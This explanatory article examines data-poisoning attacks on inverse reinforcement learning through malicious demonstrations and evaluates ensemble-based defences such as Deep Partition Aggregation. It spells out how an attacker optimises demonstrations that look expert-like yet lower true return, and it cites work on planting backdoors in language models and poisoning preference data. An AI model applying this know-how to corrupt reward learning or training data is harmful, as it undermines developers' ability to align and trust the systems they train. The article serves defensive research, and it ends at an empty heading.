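# Ensembles of learned reward functions as a defence against a few malicious demonstrations

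## Learning a reward from demonstrations, and the proposed defence

Some machine-learning systems infer their goal from recorded examples of good behaviour, and a few deliberately misleading examples can distort the goal they infer. This is a form of data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts a model through its training data. One proposed defence is an ensemble of learned reward functions. The designer splits the examples into subsets, learns a separate goal from each, and has the system act on what most of those goals agree on. *Vulnerabilities in Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Demonstrations* (Alipanah, 2025), a master's thesis at the University of Waterloo, proposes this defence in a single sentence and devotes nearly all of its text to the attack.

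### A grid beside a cliff

Reinforcement learning trains an agent to collect as much reward as it can over a series of decisions. At each step the agent picks an action based on its current state, and the environment moves it to a new state. A reward function assigns a number to each step, and the total over a run is called the return. The agent's policy gives the probability of each action in every state.

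Alipanah's main test case is CliffWorld, a standard teaching example. The agent starts on one square of a grid and must reach a goal square without stepping off a cliff. It receives a reward of +10 for reaching the goal, −10 for stepping off the cliff, and −1 for every move, which encourages short routes.

For example, suppose the bottom row has six squares, with the start at the left end, the goal at the right end and four cliff squares between them. Suppose also that the agent can keep walking after a fall and that the run ends at the goal. The safe route goes up one row, across five squares and down again, which takes seven moves and gives a return of 10 − 7 = 3. The straight route takes five moves but crosses four cliff squares, so its return is 10 − 5 − 40 = −35.

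The reward function here is easy to write down, but for most real tasks nobody can write one reliably. For example, an agent rewarded for a clean room may learn to hide the mess. One way round this is to learn the reward from demonstrations. A demonstration is a recorded trajectory, the sequence of states and actions in one run, offered as an example of good behaviour.

An agent can learn from demonstrations in two main ways. Imitation learning in its simplest form, behavioural cloning, copies the demonstrator's action in each state. A small mistake can take the agent into a state that no demonstration covers, where it makes further mistakes. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead tries to infer the reward function that the demonstrator was pursuing, and then trains an agent on it. With the right reward, the agent can plan a sensible route even from a state that no demonstrator visited,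 but with a corrupted reward it will plan just as competently towards the wrong goal.

### How maximum-entropy IRL infers the reward

Most IRL methods start from a list of features, which are measurable properties of a step. For a self-driving car these might include speed and the distance to the vehicle ahead. In the grid three features are enough: whether the agent reached the goal, how many cliff squares it entered and how many moves it made. The reward is a weighted sum of the features,

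$$R(s,a) = w^\top \phi(s,a),$$

where $\phi(s,a)$ is the list of feature values for action $a$ in state $s$, and $w$ holds the weights. The true weights in the grid are (10, −10, −1). IRL has to recover $w$ from the demonstrations.

It does so through feature expectations, the average amount of each feature that a policy or a set of demonstrations accumulates over a run. The safe route has feature totals (1, 0, 7) and the straight route has (1, 4, 5). Because the reward is a weighted sum of the features, two policies with the same feature expectations earn the same return under any weights. A learner that matches the expert's feature expectations therefore does as well as the expert under the true weights, even though it never sees them.

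Matching alone leaves many candidates, because different mixtures of routes can have the same averages. Maximum-entropy IRL (MaxEnt IRL), which Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, picks the least committal one: the probability distribution over trajectories that is as spread out as possible while still matching the demonstrations' averages. That distribution has a simple form, in which a trajectory's probability grows exponentially with its total reward:

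$$P(\tau \mid w) = \frac{\exp(w^\top \phi(\tau))}{Z(w)}.$$

Here $\phi(\tau)$ is the feature total of trajectory $\tau$, and $Z(w)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one.

The algorithm first averages the feature totals of all the demonstrations to get $\mu_E$, and guesses some initial weights. It then repeatedly computes the policy that the current weights imply and that policy's feature expectations, $\mu_w$, and moves the weights in the direction of $\mu_E - \mu_w$, which is the gradient of the likelihood. For example, if the demonstrators entered the cliff less often than the current policy does, the cliff weight goes down. The algorithm stops when $\mu_E$ and $\mu_w$ agree to within a tolerance.

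An attacker can influence the learned reward through $\mu_E$, which is a plain average over the $N$ demonstrations. Each demonstration counts for $1/N$, and nothing in the loop checks whether it should. Suppose nine demonstrators take the safe route and one malicious demonstrator walks straight across the cliff. The average becomes (1, 0.4, 6.8), and the learner must now find weights under which an agent enters 0.4 cliff squares per run on average.

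If the two routes are the only ones possible, the sum is short. The straight route must have probability 1/10, so its odds against the safe route are 1 to 9. The straight route has four more cliff squares and two fewer moves, which gives

$$4w_{\text{cliff}} - 2w_{\text{move}} = \ln(1/9) \approx -2.2.$$

With the move weight held at its true value of −1, the cliff weight comes out at about −1.05, where the true value is −10. One demonstration in ten has shrunk the inferred danger of the cliff to roughly a tenth. (With nine safe runs alone, the fitted penalty would have kept growing until a stopping rule or a regularisation term halted it.)

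The effect depends on how the agent uses the reward. An agent that samples routes in proportion to the fitted probabilities now crosses the cliff in one run out of ten. An agent that maximises the reward still takes the safe route in this example, but that route's reward advantage has dropped from 38 points to 2.2. Such a small margin would be easier to overturn in a larger grid with intermediate routes that cross only part of the cliff.

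MaxEnt IRL copes well with demonstrators' honest mistakes, because it treats a clumsy run as a less probable one and errors in different directions partly cancel in the average. Deliberate errors all point the same way, and in CliffWorld Alipanah found that 10% malicious demonstrations did about as much damage as 50% random ones. Even without an attacker, fitting by maximum likelihood, as MaxEnt IRL does, tends to give higher reward to whatever the demonstrators did often, whether or not it was good, as Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*.

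The inferred reward is also never the only one that fits the demonstrations. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes the IRL problem as inherently ill-posed for this reason. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it fits any demonstration. Doubling all the rewards in the grid leaves the best route unchanged. Reward shaping, which adds to each transition's reward the change in some function of the state, also leaves it unchanged. For example, an agent might gain a point for each square it moves towards the goal and lose one for each square it moves away.

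### Rewards from comparisons

Much of the evidence on poisoned rewards comes from a neighbouring technique, preference learning, which developers use to align language models. The raw material is a set of comparisons. Each consists of a prompt, two responses, and a label from a person (or often from another language model acting as judge) that marks the better response. A reward model then learns to score single responses so that the preferred ones come out higher. The usual recipe is the Bradley–Terry model, under which the probability that response A beats response B is

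$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r(A) - r(B)),$$

where $r$ is the score and $\sigma$ is the S-shaped logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Training minimises $-\log \sigma(r(A) - r(B))$ over the comparisons in which A was the preferred response, the loss that *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) sets out. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts it, this is logistic regression on reward differences. The scores have no natural zero, and where the comparisons provide no coverage they are extrapolation.

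Preference learning, like IRL, fits a reward to data from people whom the developer may not know, and an attacker can exploit this step. *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that measures how far poisoned preference data can steer language models. However, a poisoned comparison affects the gap between two scores, while a malicious demonstration is a whole run of behaviour that shifts every feature average at once. Results on comparisons therefore indicate what might happen with demonstrations, but the size of the effect may differ.

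### The proposal

Alipanah suggests, as future work, three ways to make IRL itself robust, so that it doesn't need a separate filter to catch bad demonstrations. The first two are to optimise against the worst case and to give outlying trajectories less weight. The third is to learn an ensemble of reward functions from different subsets of the demonstrations, and derive the final policy from "a consensus that could mitigate the impact of a few malicious examples".

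Alipanah did not test the idea, and the sentence leaves most of the design open. It does not specify the number of subsets or require them to be disjoint. It also does not define consensus, which could mean an average of the rewards, a median, or a vote on the next action.

The reasoning behind the defence comes from earlier work on classification. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) treats Deep Partition Aggregation as representative of aggregation defences. In this method, the designer splits the training data into disjoint subsets, trains one classifier on each and takes a majority vote. Each training example can then influence only a bounded number of votes. To change the outcome, an attacker has to poison enough examples to change enough votes, and the designer can calculate how many that is.

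The argument can be applied to IRL by splitting 100 demonstrations, two of them malicious, into ten parts of ten and learning one reward function, a member of the ensemble, from each part. The two malicious demonstrations can fall in at most two parts, so at least eight members learn only from honest demonstrations. Learning a single reward function from all 100 demonstrations would let the malicious pair affect it. However, each member of the ensemble learns from only a tenth of the data, and in any part that contains a malicious demonstration, the attacker's share rises from 2% to at least 10%.

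A majority is harder to define for reward functions than for classifiers. Two classifiers agree on an input if they give it the same label. Reward functions assign a number to every state, so two of them may agree about a cliff but disagree about everything else, or imply the same route without having any number in common. Taking a majority of reward functions therefore requires first deciding what counts as agreement.

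No published test of the proposal in IRL appears to exist as of October 2026. *Adversarial Attacks in Imitation Learning (AIRL)* (2025), Alipanah's other listed work, describes a project that attacks a different IRL method without access to the model's internal parameters. Related work by others comes close to testing the proposal, but each piece lacks some part of such a test.

The closest existing method in form is federated IRL, in which separate machines learn from their own demonstrations and share only the results. In *Can Optimal Transport Improve Federated Inverse Reinforcement Learning?*, Millard and Baheri (2026) have each machine run MaxEnt IRL locally, then combine the learned rewards into a "consensus reward" using a Wasserstein barycenter, a kind of average that takes into account how far apart in the grid two rewards place their peaks. The method is meant for machines with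 little data and differing environments. Its error bound grows with the square root of the machines' average error, which they interpret to mean that a single weak machine cannot dominate, but this reassurance does not extend to a hostile machine. If nine machines have an error of 0.1 and an attacker pushes the tenth machine's error from 0.1 to 10, the average rises from 0.1 to 1.09 and the bound more than triples, other things equal.

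Kim and colleagues also combine evidence across demonstrators, but more strictly. For each demonstrator, they find all the rewards under which that person's behaviour falls short of optimal by no more than a declared amount, and they keep only the rewards that pass this test for everyone. Their guarantees assume that the declared amounts are true. A malicious demonstrator who falsely claims to be nearly optimal could eliminate the true reward, because failing the test for one demonstrator is enough to rule a reward out.

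Other researchers have used ensembles against an attacker, but without learning rewards. *COPA* (2022) addresses offline reinforcement learning, which trains on a fixed log of past experience. It splits the log into parts, trains a policy on each, and has the policies vote on actions. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) reports the closest thing to a direct test of the defence, using preference data. An attacker manipulated 10% of the comparisons to insert a chosen topic into a language model's output. With "Trump" as the target and a low sampling temperature, the attack succeeded 35.7% of the time against a single small model and 1.49% against 20 models voting on each word fragment.

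The clean-majority argument may not explain this large drop. If the split was random, the poisoned tenth of the data would have ended up in practically all of the 20 parts. More likely, the attack worked on each model only some of the time, and seldom on most of them at once. It is unknown whether reward functions learned from demonstrations would fail as independently.

Anyone who wants to build the defence for IRL has to settle what Alipanah's sentence leaves open, in roughly this order:

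1. Set the attack budget, $k$: the largest number of malicious demonstrations that the defence should withstand.
2. Split the demonstrations into parts.
3. Learn one reward function from each part.
4. Make the learned rewards comparable, so that differences of scale or shaping do not pass for disagreement.
5. Combine them with a consensus rule, such as a mean, a median or a majority vote.
6. Derive a policy from the result.
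7. Test that policy against an attacker who knows about the first six steps.

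## How much damage a few malicious demonstrations do

To set the attack budget, $k$, the designer needs to know how many malicious demonstrations an attacker could supply and how many it takes to harm an undefended learner. If the attacker can't supply enough to do harm, an ensemble adds computation but no protection. Otherwise, $k$ should be at least the number the attacker could supply.

The supply depends on who may submit demonstrations. The harm is a matter for experiment, and the most detailed experiments on IRL are Alipanah's.

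### An attacker who has to look like an expert

Alipanah assumes an attacker who supplies a fraction $\delta$ of the demonstrations but can't change the learning algorithm. The attacker knows the true reward weights, how the environment responds to each action and how the expert behaves. The attacker wants the agent trained on the learned reward to earn as little true reward as possible.

Runs that were simply as bad as possible would be easy to spot, so the malicious demonstrations also have to resemble the expert's. Their feature expectations, $\mu_A$, must stay within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the expert's, $\mu_E$:

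$$\lVert \mu_A - \mu_E \rVert_2 \le \varepsilon.$$

This is ordinary straight-line distance. The safe and straight routes in the grid beside the cliff, with feature totals (1, 0, 7) and (1, 4, 5), are $\sqrt{0 + 16 + 4} \approx 4.5$ apart. With $\varepsilon = 5$ the attacker could submit only cliff crossings. With $\varepsilon = 1$ fewer than one in four malicious runs could cross the cliff, and the rest would have to be safe. The limit applies to the average of the malicious runs, so a single run can exceed it.

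The attacker searches for the most harmful policy within the limit by optimising over the expected number of times a policy takes each action in each state at each time step. Both the true return and the feature expectations are linear in these numbers, so a standard convex solver can find the best attack. The attacker then divides the number for each action by the total for its state to recover a policy, and runs that policy to produce demonstrations.

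### Why a small share has an effect

With a malicious share $\delta$, the feature average that MaxEnt IRL tries to match is

$$\mu_{\text{mix}} = (1-\delta)\mu_E + \delta\mu_A = \mu_E + \delta(\mu_A - \mu_E).$$

The learner's target therefore moves by $\delta$ times the attacker's deviation. The deviation has length at most $\varepsilon$, so the target moves by at most $\delta\varepsilon$. With 10% malicious demonstrations and $\varepsilon = 5$, it moves by at most 0.5.

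If the true reward is a weighted sum of the same features, the effect on the return is just as simple. A policy that matches the mixed average exactly earns

$$V_{\text{mix}} = (1-\delta)V_E + \delta V_A,$$

where $V_E$ and $V_A$ are the true returns of the expert and of the attacker's policy. Alipanah concludes from this that the attacker can do no better than to submit the demonstrations with the lowest true return that the similarity limit allows. For example, one cliff crossing among nine safe runs gives $0.9 \times 3 + 0.1 \times (-35) = -0.8$, where the expert earns 3.

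The formula also gives an upper bound on the loss, $\delta\varepsilon\lVert w^*\rVert$, where $w^*$ holds the true weights. The grid's weights, (10, −10, −1), have a length of about 14.2, so a shift of 0.5 can cause a loss of at most 7.1 points. The bound depends on the product of $\delta$ and $\varepsilon$, so 10% of the data at a distance of 5 moves the target as far as 50% at a distance of 1. The attacker's share of the data matters, not the number of demonstrations, so two malicious runs among 20 can do as much damage as 100 among 1,000.

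This arithmetic describes an agent that reproduces the mixed average. Designers usually train a new agent to maximise the learned reward, which can do better or much worse. In the ten-run example, it still takes the safe route and loses nothing. If a stronger attack made the straight route's learned score higher than the safe route's, the agent would cross the cliff on every run and earn −35. For a reward maximiser, the damage can therefore increase in jumps, and the ceiling of $\delta\varepsilon\lVert w^*\rVert$ no longer holds.

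### Measurements in two grids

Alipanah tested the attack in CliffWorld and in Four Rooms, a larger grid in which the agent must move through narrow passages between rooms. For each grid she generated 1,000 expert runs, 1,000 malicious runs and 1,000 random ones. The expert mostly chose good actions, with some randomness. The random policy was subject to the same limit $\varepsilon$ as the attacker, so any difference between the two comes from the attacker's choice of direction.

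Each training set held 1,000 runs, so at $\delta = 0.1$, 100 malicious runs replaced 100 expert ones. MaxEnt IRL inferred a reward from the mixture, a new agent trained on that reward from scratch, and Alipanah scored the agent by its average return under the true reward.

| | CliffWorld | Four Rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Steps per run | 10 | 50 |
| Reward for the goal | +10 | +1 |
| Penalty for the hazard | −10 | −3 |
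| Cost of each step | −1 | −1 |
| Largest $\varepsilon$ tested | 10 | 30 |
| Random seeds averaged | 30 | 24 |

In CliffWorld, 10% malicious data did about as much damage as 50% random data. If damage grows in proportion to the share of bad data, as the formula predicts, each malicious run did about five times the harm of a random one. Neither kind did much harm when $\varepsilon$ was very small. As $\varepsilon$ grew, the damage from random runs levelled off, while the damage from malicious runs kept rising. The malicious runs tended to go wrong near the edge of the cliff, although nothing in the optimisation singles out those squares.

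In a conference poster on the same work, *Exploiting Demonstration Vulnerabilities*, Alipanah and Pant (2025) report that 10% malicious demonstrations lowered the average return in CliffWorld by about 10 points. They do not tie this figure to a particular $\varepsilon$. By the formula, a 10% share can lower the return by 10 points only if a malicious run earns about 100 points less than an expert's. Each step into the cliff loses 11 points, so in a ten-step run the attacker would have to spend most of the run in the cliff. So either the malicious runs were far from subtle, or the new agent lost more than the formula allows.

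Alipanah and Pant also found that the return fell almost linearly as $\delta$ and $\varepsilon$ grew, and that an attacker who stayed close to the expert did limited damage even with a large share of the demonstrations. If the linear trend holds below 10%, a malicious share of 1% would lower the return by about one point, and two malicious runs in 1,000 would lower it by about 0.2 points. These results suggest that a handful of malicious demonstrations seriously threatens MaxEnt IRL mainly when the dataset is small.

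In Four Rooms the return declined gradually, and it dropped steeply only when both the malicious share and $\varepsilon$ were near the top of their ranges. Malicious runs were still consistently worse than random ones, but by a smaller margin. Alipanah gives three reasons for the difference:

- The larger grid has more features, which makes it harder to find a deviation that reliably misleads the learner.
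- Over 50 steps, a few visits to bad squares have little weight in the feature totals, and the agent has time to recover from a mistake.
- The hazard costs 3 points and not 10.

The two grids differ in all these respects at once, so the experiments can't show which matters most. The penalties alone could explain much of the difference. If the features are the same three counts in both grids, the true weights in Four Rooms, (1, −3, −1), have a length of about 3.3, and the upper bound on the loss for a given $\delta$ and $\varepsilon$ is less than a quarter of CliffWorld's.

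The results also come from a narrow set of experiments. Computing the attack takes a lot of computation when there are many states, so the experiments used only small grids with discrete states and actions. All runs had a fixed length, and MaxEnt IRL was the only algorithm attacked. A real attacker would probably know less about the environment and the true reward, and might do less damage. But the attacker in these experiments plans against a single learner, not an ensemble, so the figures don't measure what an adaptive attacker could do to the proposed defence. A project page for the conference version, *Generating Malicious Demonstration Policies to Exploit Vulnerabilities in IRL* (Alipanah and Pant, 2025), calls the attack "black-box", while the thesis calls it "white-box". The labels may refer to different things, since the attacker knows the environment but only adds to the learner's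 data.

### Tasks that are expensive to attack

Theoretical work on a related attack supports the idea that the damage depends on the task. In reward poisoning, the attacker alters the rewards an agent receives while it learns, to steer it towards a chosen target policy. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) identifies when this requires little tampering in linear Markov decision processes, whose rewards and transition probabilities are linear in a set of features. "Little" here means that the total amount of tampering grows more slowly than the number of training episodes.

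The test is whether a substitute reward function, built from the same features, can leave the rewards along the target policy unchanged while making each of that policy's actions better than every alternative by a positive margin. If it can, the attacker needs to alter a reward only when the agent strays from the target, which a competent learner does less and less often, so the tampering tapers off. Otherwise, any successful attack requires a total amount of tampering proportional to the number of episodes, even against a standard algorithm with no defence.

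Features can protect a task when actions share them. Suppose the agent makes one decision and the reward is 0.8 times a single feature. The good action has a feature value of 1 and earns 0.8, and the attacker's action has a value of 0.5 and earns 0.4. Any substitute reward function that keeps the attacker's action at 0.4 must keep the weight at 0.8, so the good action still earns 0.8 and the attack fails. If each action had its own feature, the attacker could cut the good action's reward to 0.1 without changing the reward for the other action.

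Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues checked the test on three simulated control tasks, which were a running robot, a car that has to climb a hill and a pendulum. An algorithm first learned a linear description of each task. Where the test predicted that the attack would succeed, the agent adopted the attacker's policy in 97% to 100% of cases. Where it predicted that the attack would fail, the agent did not adopt that policy in 88% to 93% of cases. The prediction for the same task could change depending on which features the algorithm happened to learn.

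The test doesn't transfer directly to malicious demonstrations, because a reward poisoner can intervene at every step of training, while a malicious demonstrator influences the reward only through the recorded runs. But IRL relies on features that the designer chooses, and these may matter in a similar way. For example, if a single feature counts every kind of hazard, an attacker who walks into one hazard lowers the learned penalty for all of them. If each hazard has its own feature, the attacker has to walk into each one to have the same effect. A designer therefore can't treat the 10% from CliffWorld as a general danger level, and should run the attack on a simulation of the actual task and its features.

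### A student study with cruder attackers

*Conflict in the World of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Koev, 2024), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, offers weak evidence from another algorithm, adversarial IRL, which trains two neural networks against each other. One produces behaviour, the other learns to tell it from the demonstrations, and the reward comes from the second network's judgements. Koev's malicious demonstrators pursued the exact negative of the true reward and did not try to look like experts. In a grid where the agent collects gold and gems, they walked to a dragon's square and stayed there until it killed them.

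In all three environments (two versions of a Moon-landing game and the dragon grid), the agent learned as well with 10% malicious demonstrations as with none, and failed to learn with 25% or 50%. The smallest portion that did harm was a quarter of the data, which hardly supports the conclusion Koev, Cavalcante Siebert and Mone draw on a poster about the study, that even a small portion of malicious demonstrations had a great impact. Each agent had only one training run, so chance could have shifted any of the results.

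The contrast with CliffWorld could come from the algorithm, the tasks or the style of attack. Adversarial IRL doesn't always average its demonstrations as MaxEnt IRL does. When half the demonstrators in the dragon grid collected only gold and half only gems, none of them maliciously, the learned reward favoured gold and penalised gems. A learner that fits one group in this way might be unaffected by a small malicious minority but fail abruptly with a larger one. Koev also suspects that fewer malicious demonstrations would cause failure in more complex tasks. Alipanah found the opposite, but neither study varied complexity on its own.

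If a given learner is unharmed when 10% of its demonstrations are malicious, an ensemble with a budget below 10% gives it no extra protection and leaves each reward function with a smaller training set.

### Demonstrations, contributors or a share

The budget also needs a unit, and each choice of unit assumes something different about what limits the attacker.

| Unit | Assumed limit on the attacker | When the assumption fails |
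|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Can submit only so many runs | Runs are cheap to produce and nobody caps them |
| Contributors | Controls only so many people or accounts | Accounts are free to open or easy to steal |
| Share of the data | Supplies only a certain fraction, however large the dataset grows | The attacker can add data faster than honest contributors |

Research on language models suggests measuring an attack by the number of malicious examples rather than their share of the data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on datasets of 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The number of malicious documents needed to plant a backdoor, a hidden response to some trigger, stayed nearly constant across these sizes. They found the same pattern in fine-tuning,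 the later training that adapts a finished model. Assuming that such an attacker needs to control 1% of the data would therefore badly overstate the requirement when the dataset is large.

MaxEnt IRL behaves differently because it averages over all the demonstrations, so each honest one dilutes the malicious ones. A backdoor probably isn't diluted this way because clean documents rarely contain the trigger. Malicious demonstrations could similarly avoid dilution in IRL if the reward is a flexible neural network and they visit states that honest demonstrations don't. More honest data from other states might then do little to correct the reward in those states.

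Robust statistics usually measures an attacker's budget as a share of the data. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016), for example, studies learning when a significant fraction of the data is arbitrary. The damage formula for MaxEnt IRL also uses the share $\delta$ rather than a count. But an ensemble's guarantee depends on how many parts the attacker can reach, so the designer has to convert the share into a number of malicious runs, $k$. In a dataset of 1,000 runs, a budget of 10% means $k = 100$.

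Counting contributors makes sense when each person supplies several runs. *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches* (2017) studies the statistical version of this problem, in which data come in batches from many sources, and the hostile sources can choose their data after seeing everyone else's. *Learning Structured Distributions From Untrusted Batches* (2020) gives crowdsourcing as an example and examines whether knowing which samples came from the same user can make the estimate more robust. The grouping can't help if each user supplies only one sample. Chen, Li and Moitra point out in *Efficiently Learning Structured Distributions from Untrusted Batches* (2019) that an error proportional to the hostile share is unavoidable in that case.

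If the designer can verify identities, it is usually best to split the ensemble's training data by contributor. Suppose 50 people supply 20 runs each and the designer wants to withstand any two of them. Those two people supply 4% of the data, and by the near-linear trend an undefended learner in CliffWorld would lose about four points. A random split could scatter their 40 runs over as many as 40 parts. If the designer keeps each person's runs together, the two attackers can contaminate at most two parts, so the parts can be much larger.

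## Splitting the demonstrations among the members

The designer can give the members disjoint subsets of the demonstrations, let the subsets overlap according to a fixed plan, or draw them at random.

### Disjoint parts

If the parts are disjoint, $k$ malicious demonstrations can contaminate at most $k$ members. With $m$ parts, the clean members outnumber $k$ contaminated ones only when $m - k > k$, so the designer needs at least $2k + 1$ parts.

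This limits how many demonstrations each member can have. If the designer splits $N$ demonstrations evenly, each part holds $N/m$ of them, and because $m$ is larger than $2k$,

$$\frac{N}{m} < \frac{N}{2k} = \frac{1}{2\delta},$$

where $\delta = k/N$ is the malicious share. The limit doesn't depend on the size of the dataset. To withstand a malicious share of 10% in the worst case, each member must learn from fewer than five demonstrations, whether the designer has 100 or a million. At 1% the limit is 50. Collecting more data allows larger parts only if the attacker's contribution grows more slowly than everyone else's.

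With 100 demonstrations, the designer's options include these:

| Demonstrations per part | Members | Malicious demonstrations withstood |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 2 |
| 10 | 10 | 4 |
| 5 | 20 | 9 |
| 4 | 25 | 12 |

The ensemble needs at least 21 parts to withstand ten malicious demonstrations, with four or five demonstrations in each part. A single malicious demonstration then makes up at least a fifth of any part that contains it. A clean majority also decides the vote only if the clean members mostly agree, so certificates depend on the vote margin and not just on the number of clean members.

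### Random subsets

Bagging, a standard way to make predictions more stable, trains each member on a random sample of the whole dataset. One malicious demonstration can then reach several members. If ten of the 100 demonstrations are malicious, the probability that a random subset of ten contains none of them is

$$\binom{90}{10} \Big/ \binom{100}{10} \approx 0.33.$$

About two thirds of the members would be contaminated, and training more of them would not change that proportion. With subsets of five demonstrations, each subset has about a 58% chance of being clean, so most members are clean on average. A small ensemble could still have a contaminated majority by chance. The chance of a clean majority is about 78% with 21 members and about 96% with 101.

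Bagging normally uses much larger subsets, because it is meant to improve accuracy. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, cite a recommendation to give each member half the data. A single malicious demonstration would then be in the training data of half the members on average. With ten malicious demonstrations among 100, about one member in 1,700 would be trained on none of them.

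Levine and Feizi argue that disjoint parts are only slightly worse than small random subsets. In their example, 200 of 60,000 training images have corrupted labels, and each member uses 50 labels. The corrupted labels would contaminate 15.4% of the members with random subsets and at most 16.7% with disjoint parts. The two figures are close because 200 corrupted labels spread over 1,200 parts rarely fall in the same part.

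That argument is weaker for a small set of demonstrations. With ten malicious runs among 100 and subsets of ten, an attacker could contaminate every disjoint part, while random subsets would leave about a third of the members clean. However, the worst-case count for disjoint parts does not depend on chance, even in a finite ensemble. Random subsets need many members to make the proportion of clean ones predictable, and each extra member requires another run of IRL.

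### Keeping an attack inside its part

Deep Partition Aggregation assigns each training example to a part using a hash function, a fixed rule that turns the example's own content into a number. The remainder after dividing that number by the number of parts determines which part the example goes to. Levine and Feizi added up the pixel values for images. The designer could hash the recorded states and actions for demonstrations.

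The rule for assigning a demonstration to a part must not depend on the other demonstrations, so that inserting one doesn't move the rest. Suppose the designer sorted the demonstrations and gave the first ten to one part, the next ten to another, and so on. A malicious demonstration inserted at the front would push the last demonstration in each part into the next. Every member's training data would change, so any member might vote differently, even though most would still have only clean data. A certificate has to show that the output would be the same without the attack, and it can do so only if the attack leaves most members exactly the same.

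Training must be repeatable for the same reason. Levine and Feizi sorted the examples within each part and fixed the random seed for each member. An IRL designer would have to do the same for the reward learner and any agent it trains along the way.

Their guarantee counts insertions and deletions, so altering an existing example counts as two changes, because the altered version may hash to a different part. A certificate based on this count therefore covers only half as many edits to honest demonstrations as additions of new ones. The clean-majority count allows more edits, because the part that lost an honest run still contains nothing malicious.

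Hashing also produces parts of unequal size. If it spreads 100 demonstrations over 20 parts, two or three parts will typically have two demonstrations or fewer. A designer who plans to collect a fixed number of demonstrations can avoid this by numbering the slots in advance and assigning the same number of slots to each part. Levine and Feizi equalised the parts in a version of their method for attackers who can change only labels. Because such attackers cannot alter the images, this version could sort the images and divide them evenly among the parts. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, this raised the average accuracy of 1,200 members from 78.6% to 80.8%.

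A simple hash such as a pixel sum might let an attacker adjust an example until it lands in a chosen part. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* proposes a weighted sum with randomly chosen weights, modulo a large prime, which is harder to manipulate. The worst-case count holds without this protection because it already assumes the most harmful placement, but an attacker who can't control the placement will usually do less damage. If ten malicious demonstrations fall at random among 20 parts of five demonstrations each, they contaminate about 8.3 parts on average, so most members will probably be clean even though the guarantee covers only nine malicious demonstrations.

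### Overlapping subsets

Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, introduced planned overlap between the members' training sets. Their method splits the data into many small pieces and copies each piece to a fixed number of members, $d$, chosen by a second hash function. Each member trains on the $d$ pieces it receives.

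For example, the designer could divide 100 demonstrations into 20 pieces of five and give each piece to two of 20 members. Each member would have ten demonstrations, as it would with ten disjoint parts. One malicious demonstration would reach two of the 20 members, the same proportion as one of ten. Five could still contaminate half the ensemble, so copying the pieces doesn't increase the number of malicious demonstrations needed to remove the clean majority.

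The gain comes from Finite Aggregation accounting for how the members vote when it calculates how far an attack could reduce the vote margin. With disjoint parts, an attacker can choose to corrupt only members that vote for the honest option, and each one switches a vote to the attacker's option. When members share pieces, some of those that a malicious demonstration reaches may already vote the attacker's way, so corrupting them achieves nothing.

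The improvement on images was small. On CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten categories, Wang and colleagues compared an ensemble trained on 50 disjoint parts with a version that copied each piece to 32 members. The second version raised the share of test images classified correctly with a guarantee against ten insertions or deletions from 46.4% to 50.3%. Accuracy without an attack hardly changed. However, the ensemble grew from 50 members to 1,600, which would require much more computation in IRL.

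As $d$ increases, Finite Aggregation approaches random resampling, in which each example has the same independent chance of reaching each member. A designer can only estimate the votes of such an ensemble by sampling, and each estimate carries a small risk of error. This risk accumulates over the inputs, and an agent that consults the ensemble at every step would produce many of them.

### The cost of small parts

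Splitting hurt performance more on some tasks than on others in the early results for Deep Partition Aggregation, which Levine and Feizi published in 2020. The last column of the table gives the largest number of insertions and deletions for which at least half the test images are proven to stay correctly classified.

| Dataset | Parts | Average images per part | Accuracy of one member | Accuracy of the ensemble | Changes withstood |
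|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77% | 96% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 50% | 93% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56% | 70% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35% | 56% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23% | 45% | None |

A network can learn a fair amount about handwritten digits from 50 examples, so MNIST could be split into thousands of parts. On CIFAR-10, members trained on so few examples were too inaccurate. An ensemble of 50 could in principle withstand 25 changes, but its members disagreed so often that the median was nine changes, or 0.02% of the data.

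The ensembles were much more accurate than their members, because members that made mistakes often chose different wrong answers. Reward functions may not benefit as much, because clean members that each learn from a few demonstrations may all lack evidence about the same rarely visited states and can then make the same mistakes.

*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* tested the method on a harder dataset of nearly 1.3 million small images in 1,000 categories. A single network classified 52.5% of the test images correctly, a three-part ensemble 35.9%, and a 16-part ensemble 18.3%. The drop in accuracy was smaller when the right category only had to be among the top 100 guesses. On that measure, the single network scored 97.0% and the 16-part ensemble 83.2%.

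Based on these results, the paper suggests that the number of parts should be at most roughly the size of the dataset divided by the number of examples one member needs to perform well. The designer can estimate how many examples a member needs by training single members on small fractions of the data. In IRL this could mean learning rewards from 10, 20 and 50 honest demonstrations in a simulation where the true reward is known. If a member needs 50, 1,000 demonstrations are enough for 20 parts, and the ensemble can withstand nine malicious demonstrations.

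Training an ensemble may take more computation for IRL than for image classification. In the same image classification experiments, using narrower networks reduced the training time, and all 16 members took 2.9 hours to train, against 5.3 for the single network. MaxEnt IRL spends most of its computation on recomputing the policy each time the weights change, however few demonstrations there are. Twenty members would therefore take roughly 20 times the computation of one, although they could run in parallel.

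### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

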